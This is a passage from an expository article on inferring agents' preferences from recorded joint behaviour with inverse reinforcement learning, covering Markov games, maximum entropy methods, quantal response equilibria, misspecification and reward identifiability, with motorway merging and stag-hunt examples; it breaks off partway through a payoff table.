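# Inferring agents' preferences from their recorded joint behaviour with neural networks

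## The problem of reading preferences from joint behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's preferences from a record of its behaviour. The field began with one agent acting alone. Its methods now extend to several agents in the same place, where each one's movements depend on what it wants and what the others do. A common example is two cars meeting at a motorway on-ramp.

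Car A is on the motorway, and car B is on the ramp and must join before its lane runs out. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) uses this scene to introduce the field, and NGSIM, a collection of real vehicle trajectories, contains such encounters. A recording gives each car's position at each instant, from which one can work out speeds and accelerations, but it does not include what the drivers wanted. The driver of B may want to reach cruising speed quickly, to keep a wide gap, or to get in ahead of A. The driver of A may care a great deal about holding a steady speed, or may not mind letting someone in.

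Suppose that car B slows down. Its driver may prefer low speeds, or may love speed but brake to avoid a crash because car A is alongside and leaves no room. The same driver might have accelerated if they had expected A to yield. So the braking is evidence about B's desired speed, the weight B puts on keeping its distance, and B's expectation about A, all at once. A's speed was also partly a response to B. This is why *MA-UITD* (2026), which presents a recent method for inferring rewards from joint recordings, treats interaction as a substantial further difficulty and not just as more data of the same sort.

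Engineers want to know people's preferences partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted that they could specify a reward for driving well, even though they could both drive. Another reason is that an automated car has to anticipate people it cannot question. Engineers also hope that preferences will transfer to new situations. For example, a driver's dislike of close gaps should persist when the road layout changes, even if the change makes a copied sequence of accelerations useless.

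### States, rewards and games

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a driver, a pedestrian or a robot. The state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that what happens next depends only on the state and the actions that follow. At the ramp, it might be the positions and speeds of both cars. An action is what an agent does in a state, such as braking at a certain rate. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through, together with its actions where these are available. A joint trajectory covers all the agents together.

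A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, the value of that moment to the agent. Robotics papers often use its negative and call it a cost function. Many methods assume a weighted sum,

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a),

where each feature φ measures something the agent may care about, such as the gap to the car in front, and each weight w expresses how much it matters. The weights are an example of preference parameters, a short list of numbers that fixes an agent's reward function within a given family. A desired speed is another example, if the family contains a penalty that grows as the actual speed departs from it.

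Agents look ahead, so they maximise a total of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected total from that state onwards. For a single agent, the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor make up a Markov decision process.

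A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, η, r). S is the set of states, and A is the N sets of actions, one per agent. P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) is the probability of moving to state s′ when the agents take those actions in state s, and η is the distribution of starting states. The last element, r, contains one reward function per agent, rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N), and each agent tries to maximise its own expected discounted total. The other agents' actions affect this total through both the state transitions and the rewards. An agent's best policy is therefore defined only once the others' behaviour is specified, usually with an equilibrium concept such as the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone.

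A trajectory game is simpler. In the version that Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, set out for merging traffic, each agent i chooses once, at the start, a vector aⁱ of numbers that describes its whole path up to some horizon T. The choices of all agents together determine the joint trajectory y, and agent i receives

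uⁱ(a) = ∫₀ᵀ uⁱₜ(yₜ) dμ(t),

which in discrete time is a weighted sum of its rewards along the way. The price of the simplification is that nobody reacts. A driver in a Markov game can brake when the other car surges forward, whereas in a trajectory game both plans stand from the first moment. Geiger and Straehle chose this form because it is tractable and left Markov games to later work. Over a few seconds of motorway the loss may be small. Over a longer negotiation, in which drivers probe each other and change their minds, it is harder to defend.

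### From behaviour back to rewards

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) traces a related idea in control theory to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on when a controller is optimal for some cost function. In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time, the information that reached it and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

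Their starting point is a single agent with a finite number of states, known transition probabilities and a known policy. Number the actions so that the agent takes action a₁ in every state, and let the reward R depend on the state alone. The policy is optimal if no other action ever leads to a better future. Write Pₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and V for the list of state values under the observed policy. The condition is then

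P_a₁ V ≥ Pₐ V for every other action a,

with one inequality for each state. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives it from the Bellman equation, which splits a state's value into the reward now and the discounted value of what follows. The reward now is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. The same equation gives V = R + γP_a₁V, hence V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Putting this into the condition yields

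(P_a₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Everything here except R is known. Each inequality is linear in R, so the rewards that explain the behaviour form a region with flat sides.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains an example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of white and shaded cells, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A white cell has reward w₀ and a shaded cell has reward w₁. The agent's policy is optimal exactly when w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. If w₀ is −1, for example, w₁ could be −3 or −100, but not −2. The behaviour therefore shows that shaded cells are at least about two and a half times as bad as white ones, but sets no upper limit on the ratio. Both rewards could also be zero, because every policy is then optimal.

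Ng and Russell use a heuristic to choose among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities. They pick one that makes the observed action beat the next best by the largest total margin over all states, with a preference for small rewards. This is a linear programme, which a computer solves quickly. They also give a version for the more realistic case in which the learner has only a finite set of trajectories. The heuristic excludes the all-zero reward where a better one exists, but a real driver's preferences need not make the alternatives look as bad as possible. The ambiguity persists with several agents, and *DIML* (2026) calls the inference of their rewards ill-posed unless one adds further structure.

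### A probability for every path

Real drivers are also inconsistent. The same person on the same ramp brakes a little earlier one day than the next, and a method that insists on perfect optimality has trouble with both recordings at once. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the inequalities with a probability for every possible trajectory τ:

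P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ).

Here f(τ) is the sum of the features along the path τ, θ holds the reward weights, and θ · f(τ) is the path's total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes are therefore possible, but those that lose a lot of reward are rare. The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the recorded paths, and this one favours some paths over others only as much as is needed to match those averages.

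To find θ, one maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the recorded trajectories. For a single recording τ̃, the log-likelihood is θ · f(τ̃) − log Z(θ). Raising the reward of the driver's recorded trajectory increases the first term, but the second term lowers the total when the same weights also raise the reward of other trajectories. The gradient is the average feature counts in the recordings minus the counts expected under the current model. If taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The adjustment ends when the two sets of counts agree.

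The normalising constant Z(θ), which makes the probabilities add up to one, is hard to compute because it is a sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over every path the agent could have taken. A car with five possible accelerations at each of fifty steps has 5⁵⁰ possible paths, roughly 9 × 10³⁴, and the sum changes whenever θ does. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues avoids listing the paths. It works backwards from the end, storing for each state the combined weight of all ways to continue from it, and then forwards to compute how often the agent would visit each state under the model. The computation grows with the number of states and steps, which is manageable if one can list the states.

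"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a decision process with over 300,000 states, each a road segment, and fitted it to satellite-positioning records from 25 taxi drivers. To save time, it compared each route only with a limited class of reasonably good routes. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4 per cent for a rule that always picks the fastest route. A rival inverse reinforcement learning model reached 77.7 per cent, so most of the gain over the fastest-route rule came from learning the drivers' preferences, and about one point came from the maximum entropy form.

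The normalising constant is harder to compute for a merging car, whose position and speed vary continuously. Yu and colleagues describe the constant as intractable when states and actions are numerous or continuous and the dynamics are unknown. Adding agents makes the problem worse. If each car is modelled with a grid of 1,000 states, two cars have a million joint states and three have a billion.

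The formula above also suits only environments with little randomness. Where outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version maximises causal entropy, where each action may depend on past events but not on future random ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this as the most popular formulation of IRL.

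### What neural networks add

A weighted sum can only express preferences that its features capture. A driver may accept a short gap in slow traffic and hate the same gap at high speed, and a sum of a "gap" term and a "speed" term can't express that unless somebody adds a term for the combination. A neural network can represent such a reward without the hand-made feature. The training signal is much the same as before. For each state, it is the difference between how often the state appears in the recordings and how often the model predicts it will. Backpropagation turns these differences into changes to the network's weights. As Arora and Doshi point out, such a network usually has far more parameters than a weighted sum of features, and needs more data to determine them.

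The other use of networks is to make inference fast. The methods so far search for one reward function to fit a body of recordings, but the driver in the next lane is a stranger with perhaps a few seconds of visible history. Geiger and Straehle train a network on many past scenes to map the agents' past joint trajectory directly to preference parameters, so one pass through the network gives an estimate in a new scene. No data set lists its drivers' true parameters, so the network is trained through the predictions that its estimates lead to. The estimated parameters define a game, the game's equilibria give predicted movements, and the training procedure compares these with what the cars went on to do. Training therefore tests a parameter that the designer has labelled "desired speed" only indirectly, through the predictions it helps to produce.

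### Copying and predicting without a reward

Imitation learning uses the same recordings to fit a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, and it need not mention preferences. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning from states to actions. A more elaborate form, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains the policy against a classifier that separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's. Yu and colleagues explain that a reward cannot be recovered from this classifier, because once the policy matches the expert, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action, whatever the expert wants. Imitation learning differs from IRL in purpose but not always in algorithm, since some imitation methods infer a reward as an intermediate step and then derive the policy from it.

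An end-to-end predictor maps the past trajectories of all agents to their future ones, and none of its parts has a meaning assigned in advance. It forecasts what other people will do, whereas an imitator supplies actions for a machine to carry out. Geiger and Straehle list examples built on recurrent networks, adversarial training and attention, several of which can output more than one future, such as B going first or A going first. Engineers also call a system "end-to-end trainable" when gradients flow through all of it. Geiger and Straehle's own model is trainable in that way, but it has one stage for preferences and another for the game, so it is not an end-to-end predictor in the sense used here.

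### What would count as success

People may infer rewards to recover the agents' true preferences, to predict their movements, or to choose well in situations the recordings do not contain. Success at one of these goals is weak evidence of success at the others, so each needs its own test.

Recovery is the hardest to check because it requires knowing the agents' true reward functions. Researchers can know these in simulation, where they wrote the functions themselves, so Yu and colleagues report how closely their learned rewards correlate with the true ones. Even then, comparing the numbers directly can mislead, because two reward functions can differ widely in their values and still describe the same preferences. For example, doubling every reward and adding five doesn't change the optimal policy of a Markov decision process.

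The easiest test of inferred preferences is to withhold some trajectories and measure how closely the forecasts match them, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi drivers. The test does not use the drivers' true reward functions, which nobody knew, so it cannot distinguish between two reward functions that lead to the same forecasts.

When an inferred reward is used to choose actions, the natural measure of error is how much value is lost under the agent's true reward. Arora and Doshi call this the inverse learning error. They argue that counting the states in which the learned and true policies differ is a poor substitute, since a wrong action in one crucial state can ruin the task. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can keep this loss low without recovering the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is w · μ, where w is the vector of weights and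 μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. A learner whose totals lie within ε of the expert's therefore performs within ε of the expert for every w of length at most one, including the true one.

That guarantee concerns a learner that takes the expert's place in the same environment. A car merging among strangers needs more, because it must judge how they would respond to manoeuvres that perhaps nobody in the data tried. Adams and colleagues summarise some evidence, for single agents, on whether an explicit reward helps when conditions change. Piot and colleagues found in 2013 that when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, estimating the reward tended to add error, and direct imitation did better. With simple rewards, or after a change in the dynamics, IRL clearly did better. In 2017 the same group showed that IRL can do better even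 with complicated rewards if it starts from a good representation of the reward and the transitions.

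## What is assumed about how agents choose

An analyst can infer little about a driver's wishes from a recording of car B braking on the ramp without a rule that links wishes to braking. In the single-agent methods above, Ng and Russell assumed that agents choose perfectly, while Ziebart and colleagues assumed that their choices are noisy. With several agents, the rule is a solution concept, which must also specify what each agent expects of the others. If the rule is wrong, the error distorts the inferred preferences, so that a driver who misjudges gaps, for example, appears to like short ones.

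### Versions of equilibrium

The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium. Write πᵢ for agent i's policy and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, a paper on simulating traffic, define it for Markov games by the condition

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′. Each agent does as well as it can against what the others really do, so its expectations about them must be correct.

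Agents could form correct expectations of one another if they knew each other's reward functions, and many multi-agent methods assume that they do from the start. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) object in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* that people often work with strangers, misread them and revise their views as they go. Habit and convention can give drivers some correct expectations, such as what merging traffic usually does, without revealing anything about the person in the next car. But habit and convention help least where drivers differ from one another, which is also where inferring individual preferences is most useful.

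In a local Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by a small change to its behaviour. Suppose B merges behind A but would have preferred to merge in front. Gradually shifting B's path from behind A to in front would take it through A's car, so every small change makes things worse and the merge behind A is a local equilibrium. The recording then doesn't show that B prefers to be behind. Researchers accept this weakness to make computation feasible. Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, explain that finding a full equilibrium is often intractable, so solvers look for points that satisfy each agent's first-order conditions, which roughly means that no small permitted change improves the agent's outcome to first order. Confirming that such a point is a true local optimum requires a separate check.

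In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each agent knows the initial state and fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start, as in the trajectory games of Geiger and Straehle. In a feedback equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a rule that responds to the current state. A driver who expects another driver to react may edge into the lane to make them brake, but a driver in an open-loop game takes the other's path as given and so has no such incentive. An analyst who assumes an open-loop equilibrium must therefore explain the edging in some other way, perhaps by inferring that the driver doesn't mind close gaps.

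In a generalised Nash equilibrium, one agent's choices can limit what another may do. The standard example is a minimum distance between cars, which makes where B may drive depend on where A is. This constraint assumes that drivers never give up the distance for something else they want. In one of their experiments, Armstrong and colleagues start from such a constraint, then replace it with a penalty in each agent's cost function, which saves computation. This also changes the interpretation, because keeping distance is now a weighted preference that other preferences can outweigh.

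In all these versions the agents choose independently, or at least without a common signal. A correlated equilibrium adds a signal from a device, such as a traffic light, that draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent its own part. No agent gains by disobeying. In the coarse version, each agent must decide whether to follow the device before learning its part. An analyst who leaves out a signal that the agents could see will attribute their coordination to their preferences. Even with the signal, the agents are still assumed to be perfect maximisers, and Pham and colleagues criticise coarse correlated equilibrium as a model of traffic for this reason.

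### Agents who make mistakes

The quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which the economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows mistakes. As *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) sets out the definition, each agent responds to the others through a continuous function that gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. The logit form is the most common:

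πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp(λQᵢ(s, aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(λQᵢ(s, a)).

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is the total reward agent i can expect from taking aᵢ in state s, averaged over what the others do. The sum runs over all of agent i's actions. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the agent responds to differences in reward. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows without limit the behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. With λ = 5, an action whose Qᵢ is 1 higher than another's is about 148 times as likely to be chosen.

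The exponential form also appears in maximum entropy IRL. Pham and colleagues show that an agent makes the logit response to fixed opponents when it maximises reward plus 1/λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. A QRE also requires all agents to respond in this way to each other at once. It therefore relaxes the assumption that agents optimise perfectly, but still assumes that each agent correctly anticipates how often the others will err.

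Recent methods still use this form. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) assumes logit responses with a parameter λ, and Yu and colleagues use a closely related model, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. There is some evidence that allowing for mistakes helps in modelling traffic. On two datasets of recorded driving, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, Pham and colleagues report that their QRE simulator encoded drivers' behaviour at 2.83 bits per action, 18 per cent better than a method based on coarse correlated equilibrium. Any model that allows for a sensible amount of variation would do well on this measure, so the result supports noisy choice in general more than the logit formula in particular.

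### A stag hunt, forwards and backwards

A small game shows how the assumed decision rule affects an inference. Two players each choose Stag or Hare. Stag pays 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, and Hare always pays 3. The game has three Nash equilibria. Both players choose Stag, both choose Hare, or each chooses Stag with probability 3/4, which makes the two options equally good.

Let p be the probability of Stag in a symmetric logit QRE. Stag has an expected payoff of 4p, so its advantage over Hare is 4p − 3, and p must satisfy

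p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4p − 3))).

At λ = 1 the only solution is p ≈ 0.06. The right-hand side rises with p at a rate of 4λp(1 − p), which never exceeds λ, so for λ up to 1 it can equal p only once. At λ = 5 there are three solutions: about 0.0000003, 0.83 and 0.99. Multiple solutions appear once λ passes roughly 3.59, and above that value the payoffs and λ together do not determine what the players will do.

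Now run the calculation backwards. Suppose both players choose Stag 90 per cent of the time, independently, and the analyst knows the payoffs. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

λ(4 × 0.9 − 3) = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197,

so λ ≈ 2.197/0.6 ≈ 3.66. The answer is unique, although the same λ would also allow the players to choose Stag about 95 per cent of the time, or almost never. The 90 per cent solution is also a fragile one. If the players kept adjusting to each other's recent frequencies, a small departure from it would grow. An analyst who saw 90 per cent persist for a long time might reasonably doubt the model.

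If the payoffs are unknown, the data fix only the product of λ and the payoff difference. Multiplying both payoffs by 3.66 and lowering λ from 3.66 to 1 gives the same behaviour. If the analyst instead knows that Stag pays 4 and wants the value h of Hare, then λ(3.6 − h) = 2.197, so h = 3.6 − 2.197/λ. Hare is then worth 3.0 if λ = 3.66 and 1.4 if λ = 1. An analyst who assumes a Nash equilibrium must treat players who randomise as indifferent, which gives h = 3.6. The same recorded frequency can therefore imply a value for Hare from about a third to nine-tenths of Stag's best payoff, depending on how rational the analyst assumes the players are.

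### Could the data reveal the rule as well?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that one cannot infer both an agent's preferences and the rule by which it chooses from behaviour alone. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Cade Armstrong of the work on foresightedness.) They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees at most the policy π = p(R), and they assume the observer knows it perfectly.

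Any reward function R fits any policy, because a planner, which turns reward functions into policies, may ignore its input and output that policy regardless. Further observation cannot narrow down R, since the observer already knows what the person would do in every state.

Scientists usually deal with such excess freedom by preferring simple explanations. The second step is that this remedy lets absurd explanations through. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and construct three pairs:

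- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always outputs the observed policy;
- a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the lowest.

If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, any program for the pair can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a few symbols that apply the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd pairs each consist of the policy and a few more symbols, so they are close to the minimum complexity. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits equally well. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair with reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning. For example, a careful driver's behaviour also fits a reward for crashing,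 combined with a planner that reverses that reward and so avoids crashes.

The third step, which Armstrong and Mindermann put forward as a conjecture, is that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the simplest one. A sensible account of human bias has to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and within one person, and a long search for a simple theory of human rationality has failed. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot provide these.

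The conjecture is disputable, because an explanation can be complex without being more complex than the policy it explains. If people's behaviour really comes from wants and biases, the shortest program for that behaviour may well include them. The absurd pairs, which have to contain the behaviour, would then be longer, but only by a few symbols, and a margin that small depends on the programming language. The argument may also prove too much, since one can construct equally absurd laws of physics that simply list every event. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a companion essay, points to a difference from physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable for prediction. A forecaster could likewise accept the explanation that the driver wants to crash, but a machine acting on the driver's behalf could not.

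Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge each other's wants and often agree, which they take as a sign of shared assumptions. Hardly anyone would object, for example, to assuming that drivers want to avoid collisions, which rules out the mirror-image explanation that they want to collide. But that assumption doesn't settle whether a driver who leaves a short gap prefers it or misjudges distance. Asking the driver helps only if one also assumes something about the driver's honesty and self-knowledge.

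When there is a second agent, different beliefs about that agent can also make the same behaviour fit different preferences. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls with a strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand of Bob's can beat, although Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. Seeing her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but the analyst would still need some assumption about how she plans.

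### How far a wrong rule can mislead

In practice, analysts pick a rule and accept that it is somewhat wrong. Two mathematical studies of single agents examine how much this error matters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that one rule generates the behaviour while the analyst inverts another, and ask whether the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

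The assumption of perfect optimality was not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model, the single-agent counterpart of the logit response, was much more robust. It gives the right optimal policies whenever the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the analyst also wants the correct ranking of all policies, the only harmless error is a wrong value of the rationality parameter, which just rescales the reward. The stag hunt estimates of h were wrong because fixing Stag's payoff at 4 ruled out that rescaling. None of the standard models was robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the state.

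These results require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a slightly wrong assumption can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one, which they regard as very large. Small errors in the observed policy can also produce large errors in the reward.

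A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Let γ be the discount factor and Φ(s) be any number assigned to state s. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ changes no choices, because over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state. Suppose that a driver's discount factor is 0.99 but the analyst assumes 0.98. The analyst's method may return a reward containing 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which would not affect choices if the discount factor were 0.98. With the driver's discount factor, it leaves a remainder of −0.01Φ(s′), which is −100 if Φ(s′) is 10,000.

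These are worst cases, and they arise only when the family of rewards is wide enough to contain such additions. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower family might avoid them, provided it still contains the true reward. A short list of preference parameters may therefore be safer here than a neural network that can represent any reward, though it is more likely to be unable to express the true one.

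The problem can arise in another way when there are several agents. From agent B's point of view, agent A's behaviour is part of how the world responds to B's actions. An analyst who is wrong about what B expects A to do has in effect used the wrong transition probabilities for B, which is one of the errors to which the standard models are not robust.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Wu and colleagues drop the assumption that agents know each other's rewards. Their method draws on theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others. It starts with a set of candidate reward profiles for each agent and updates the probability of each profile by Bayes' rule at every step of a recording. These probabilities model what a teammate could have concluded by that step. The method then runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning for one agent at a time, while the simulated teammate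 acts according to the changing probabilities.

The test was a simulated search-and-rescue task in which a Medic and an Explorer search a grid for victims and must be in the same place and act together to evacuate one. The data were 16 trajectories of 25 steps, generated from known rewards. In one condition the method assumed the teammate's true reward. In two others it inferred the teammate's profile from a set of candidates, which included the true reward in one condition but not in the other. The table gives the weights it recovered.

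| Agent and feature | True weight | Teammate's reward given | Inferred, truth among candidates | Inferred, truth absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: distance to victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Medic: search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Medic: triage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Medic: call for help | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
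| Explorer: distance to caller | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: search | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: evacuate | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

For the Medic, inferring the teammate's profile worked almost as well as being given it. But in all three conditions, the method estimated the weight on evacuation at less than half its true value and greatly overestimated the weight on waiting. The Explorer's estimated weights varied widely between conditions. The method reproduced behaviour better than it recovered preferences. When the true profile was not among the candidates, the Medic's feature counts differed from the recorded ones by 4.50 in total, compared with 2.38 for a fresh run with the true rewards and 30.55 for an agent with opposite goals.

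In a fourth condition, the method assumed that the teammate had opposite goals, and the weights never settled. The method therefore depends heavily on the candidate profiles, which someone has to write. In a further test, the simulated agents actually began uncertain about each other, and the method again reproduced their behaviour closely. Wu and colleagues left tests on human data to later work.

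Armstrong and colleagues relax the assumption that all agents look equally far ahead by giving each agent its own discount factor. A far-sighted driver, for example, slows for a junction earlier than a short-sighted one. The algorithm starts with estimates of the discount factors and the other cost parameters, solves for an open-loop equilibrium, compares it with the observed movements and adjusts the estimates by gradient descent. The baseline is the same procedure with every discount factor fixed at 1.

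The first experiment used 2,500 noisy observation sequences of two simulated, short-sighted delivery robots at a crossing. In the trial the paper illustrates, the method recovered the discount factor to within 0.3 per cent. Discount factors are harder to recover when they are similar and both above about 0.5, because the robots' paths then hardly change with them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore added a mild preference for values near 1 in this experiment. The second experiment used a real encounter of about six and a half seconds between two pedestrians and two cars at a junction in Aachen. On average, the method reduced trajectory error by over 33 per cent.

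Part of that gain may come from having one more adjustable number per agent. On the real recording, error remained even without added noise. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to differences between their model and how people decide, and name the open-loop assumption and the simple cost functions as likely causes. As with the taxi drivers, the method could forecast better without having found the true values.

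*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a third approach, using several demonstrators who pursue the same reward but need not act optimally. It assumes the analyst knows a bound ε on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal. The method keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator stays within that bound, so adding demonstrators can only shrink this feasible reward set or leave it unchanged. The method needs no formula for the demonstrators' mistakes, but the bounds have to come from somewhere other than the recordings, because how far someone falls short depends on what they want.

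## How far behaviour can determine preferences

Different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, even when an analyst has the right decision rule, unlimited recordings, and knowledge of the discount factor and transition probabilities. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as adding a constant. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that fits the data under the chosen solution concept. Researchers have described this set exactly for one agent. The set is larger with several agents, and the reward functions in it can describe quite different games.

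### Rewards that cancel out

The example of a wrong discount factor above used an addition to the reward that changes no choices when the discount factor is right. If Φ assigns any number to each state, the new reward for moving from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential-based reward shaping.

For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 0 on the ramp and 10 on the motorway. The driver then gets a bonus of 9 for merging and a penalty of 1 for every later step on the motorway. The penalties total 9 when discounted to the moment of merging, so they cancel the bonus. A driver who strongly likes joining the motorway and mildly dislikes being on it therefore behaves like one who doesn't care about either.

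Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied such additions as a way to guide a learning agent. They proved that these additions never change which policy is optimal. They also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other transformation preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

A perfectly optimal agent leaves even more open, because its choices show only which action is best. If the agent chooses noisily, by the logit rule, the frequencies also show by how much. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that produce a given noisy policy π when the task has a fixed end:

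rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)].

Here ν can be any function of time and state that is zero at the end. With A actions, the reward has A numbers in each state at each time step, but the policy fixes only A − 1 differences. This leaves one number per state and time step undetermined, which ν represents. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a matching result for the Boltzmann model. Two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping and by moving reward between possible next states without changing its average. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and accelerations of cars.

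Shaping is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose the inferred reward for accelerating on the ramp contains a merging bonus, set according to how often accelerating leads to a merge on that ramp. On a shorter ramp, accelerating leads to a merge less often, so the later deductions that offset the bonus also occur less often. The bonus itself doesn't change, so the inferred reward makes accelerating look too attractive. An analyst can also use this difference between ramps, because recordings from both together rule out most shaping terms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

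### Several games with the same equilibrium

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that giving each player in a Markov game its own shaping function leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, so the single-agent ambiguity carries over to every agent. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that games add another kind of ambiguity.

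Their example is a coordination game like the stag hunt above. Suppose the analyst sees both players choose Stag every time and assumes a Nash equilibrium. That implies one inequality per player, which is that each must do at least as well with Stag as with Hare when the other chooses Stag. The payoffs for (Hare, Hare) can be anything, as can each player's payoff for choosing Stag while the other chooses Hare.

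The table compares a stag hunt, which Freihaut and Ramponi use later in their paper, with two alternatives they construct. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Stag hunt | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
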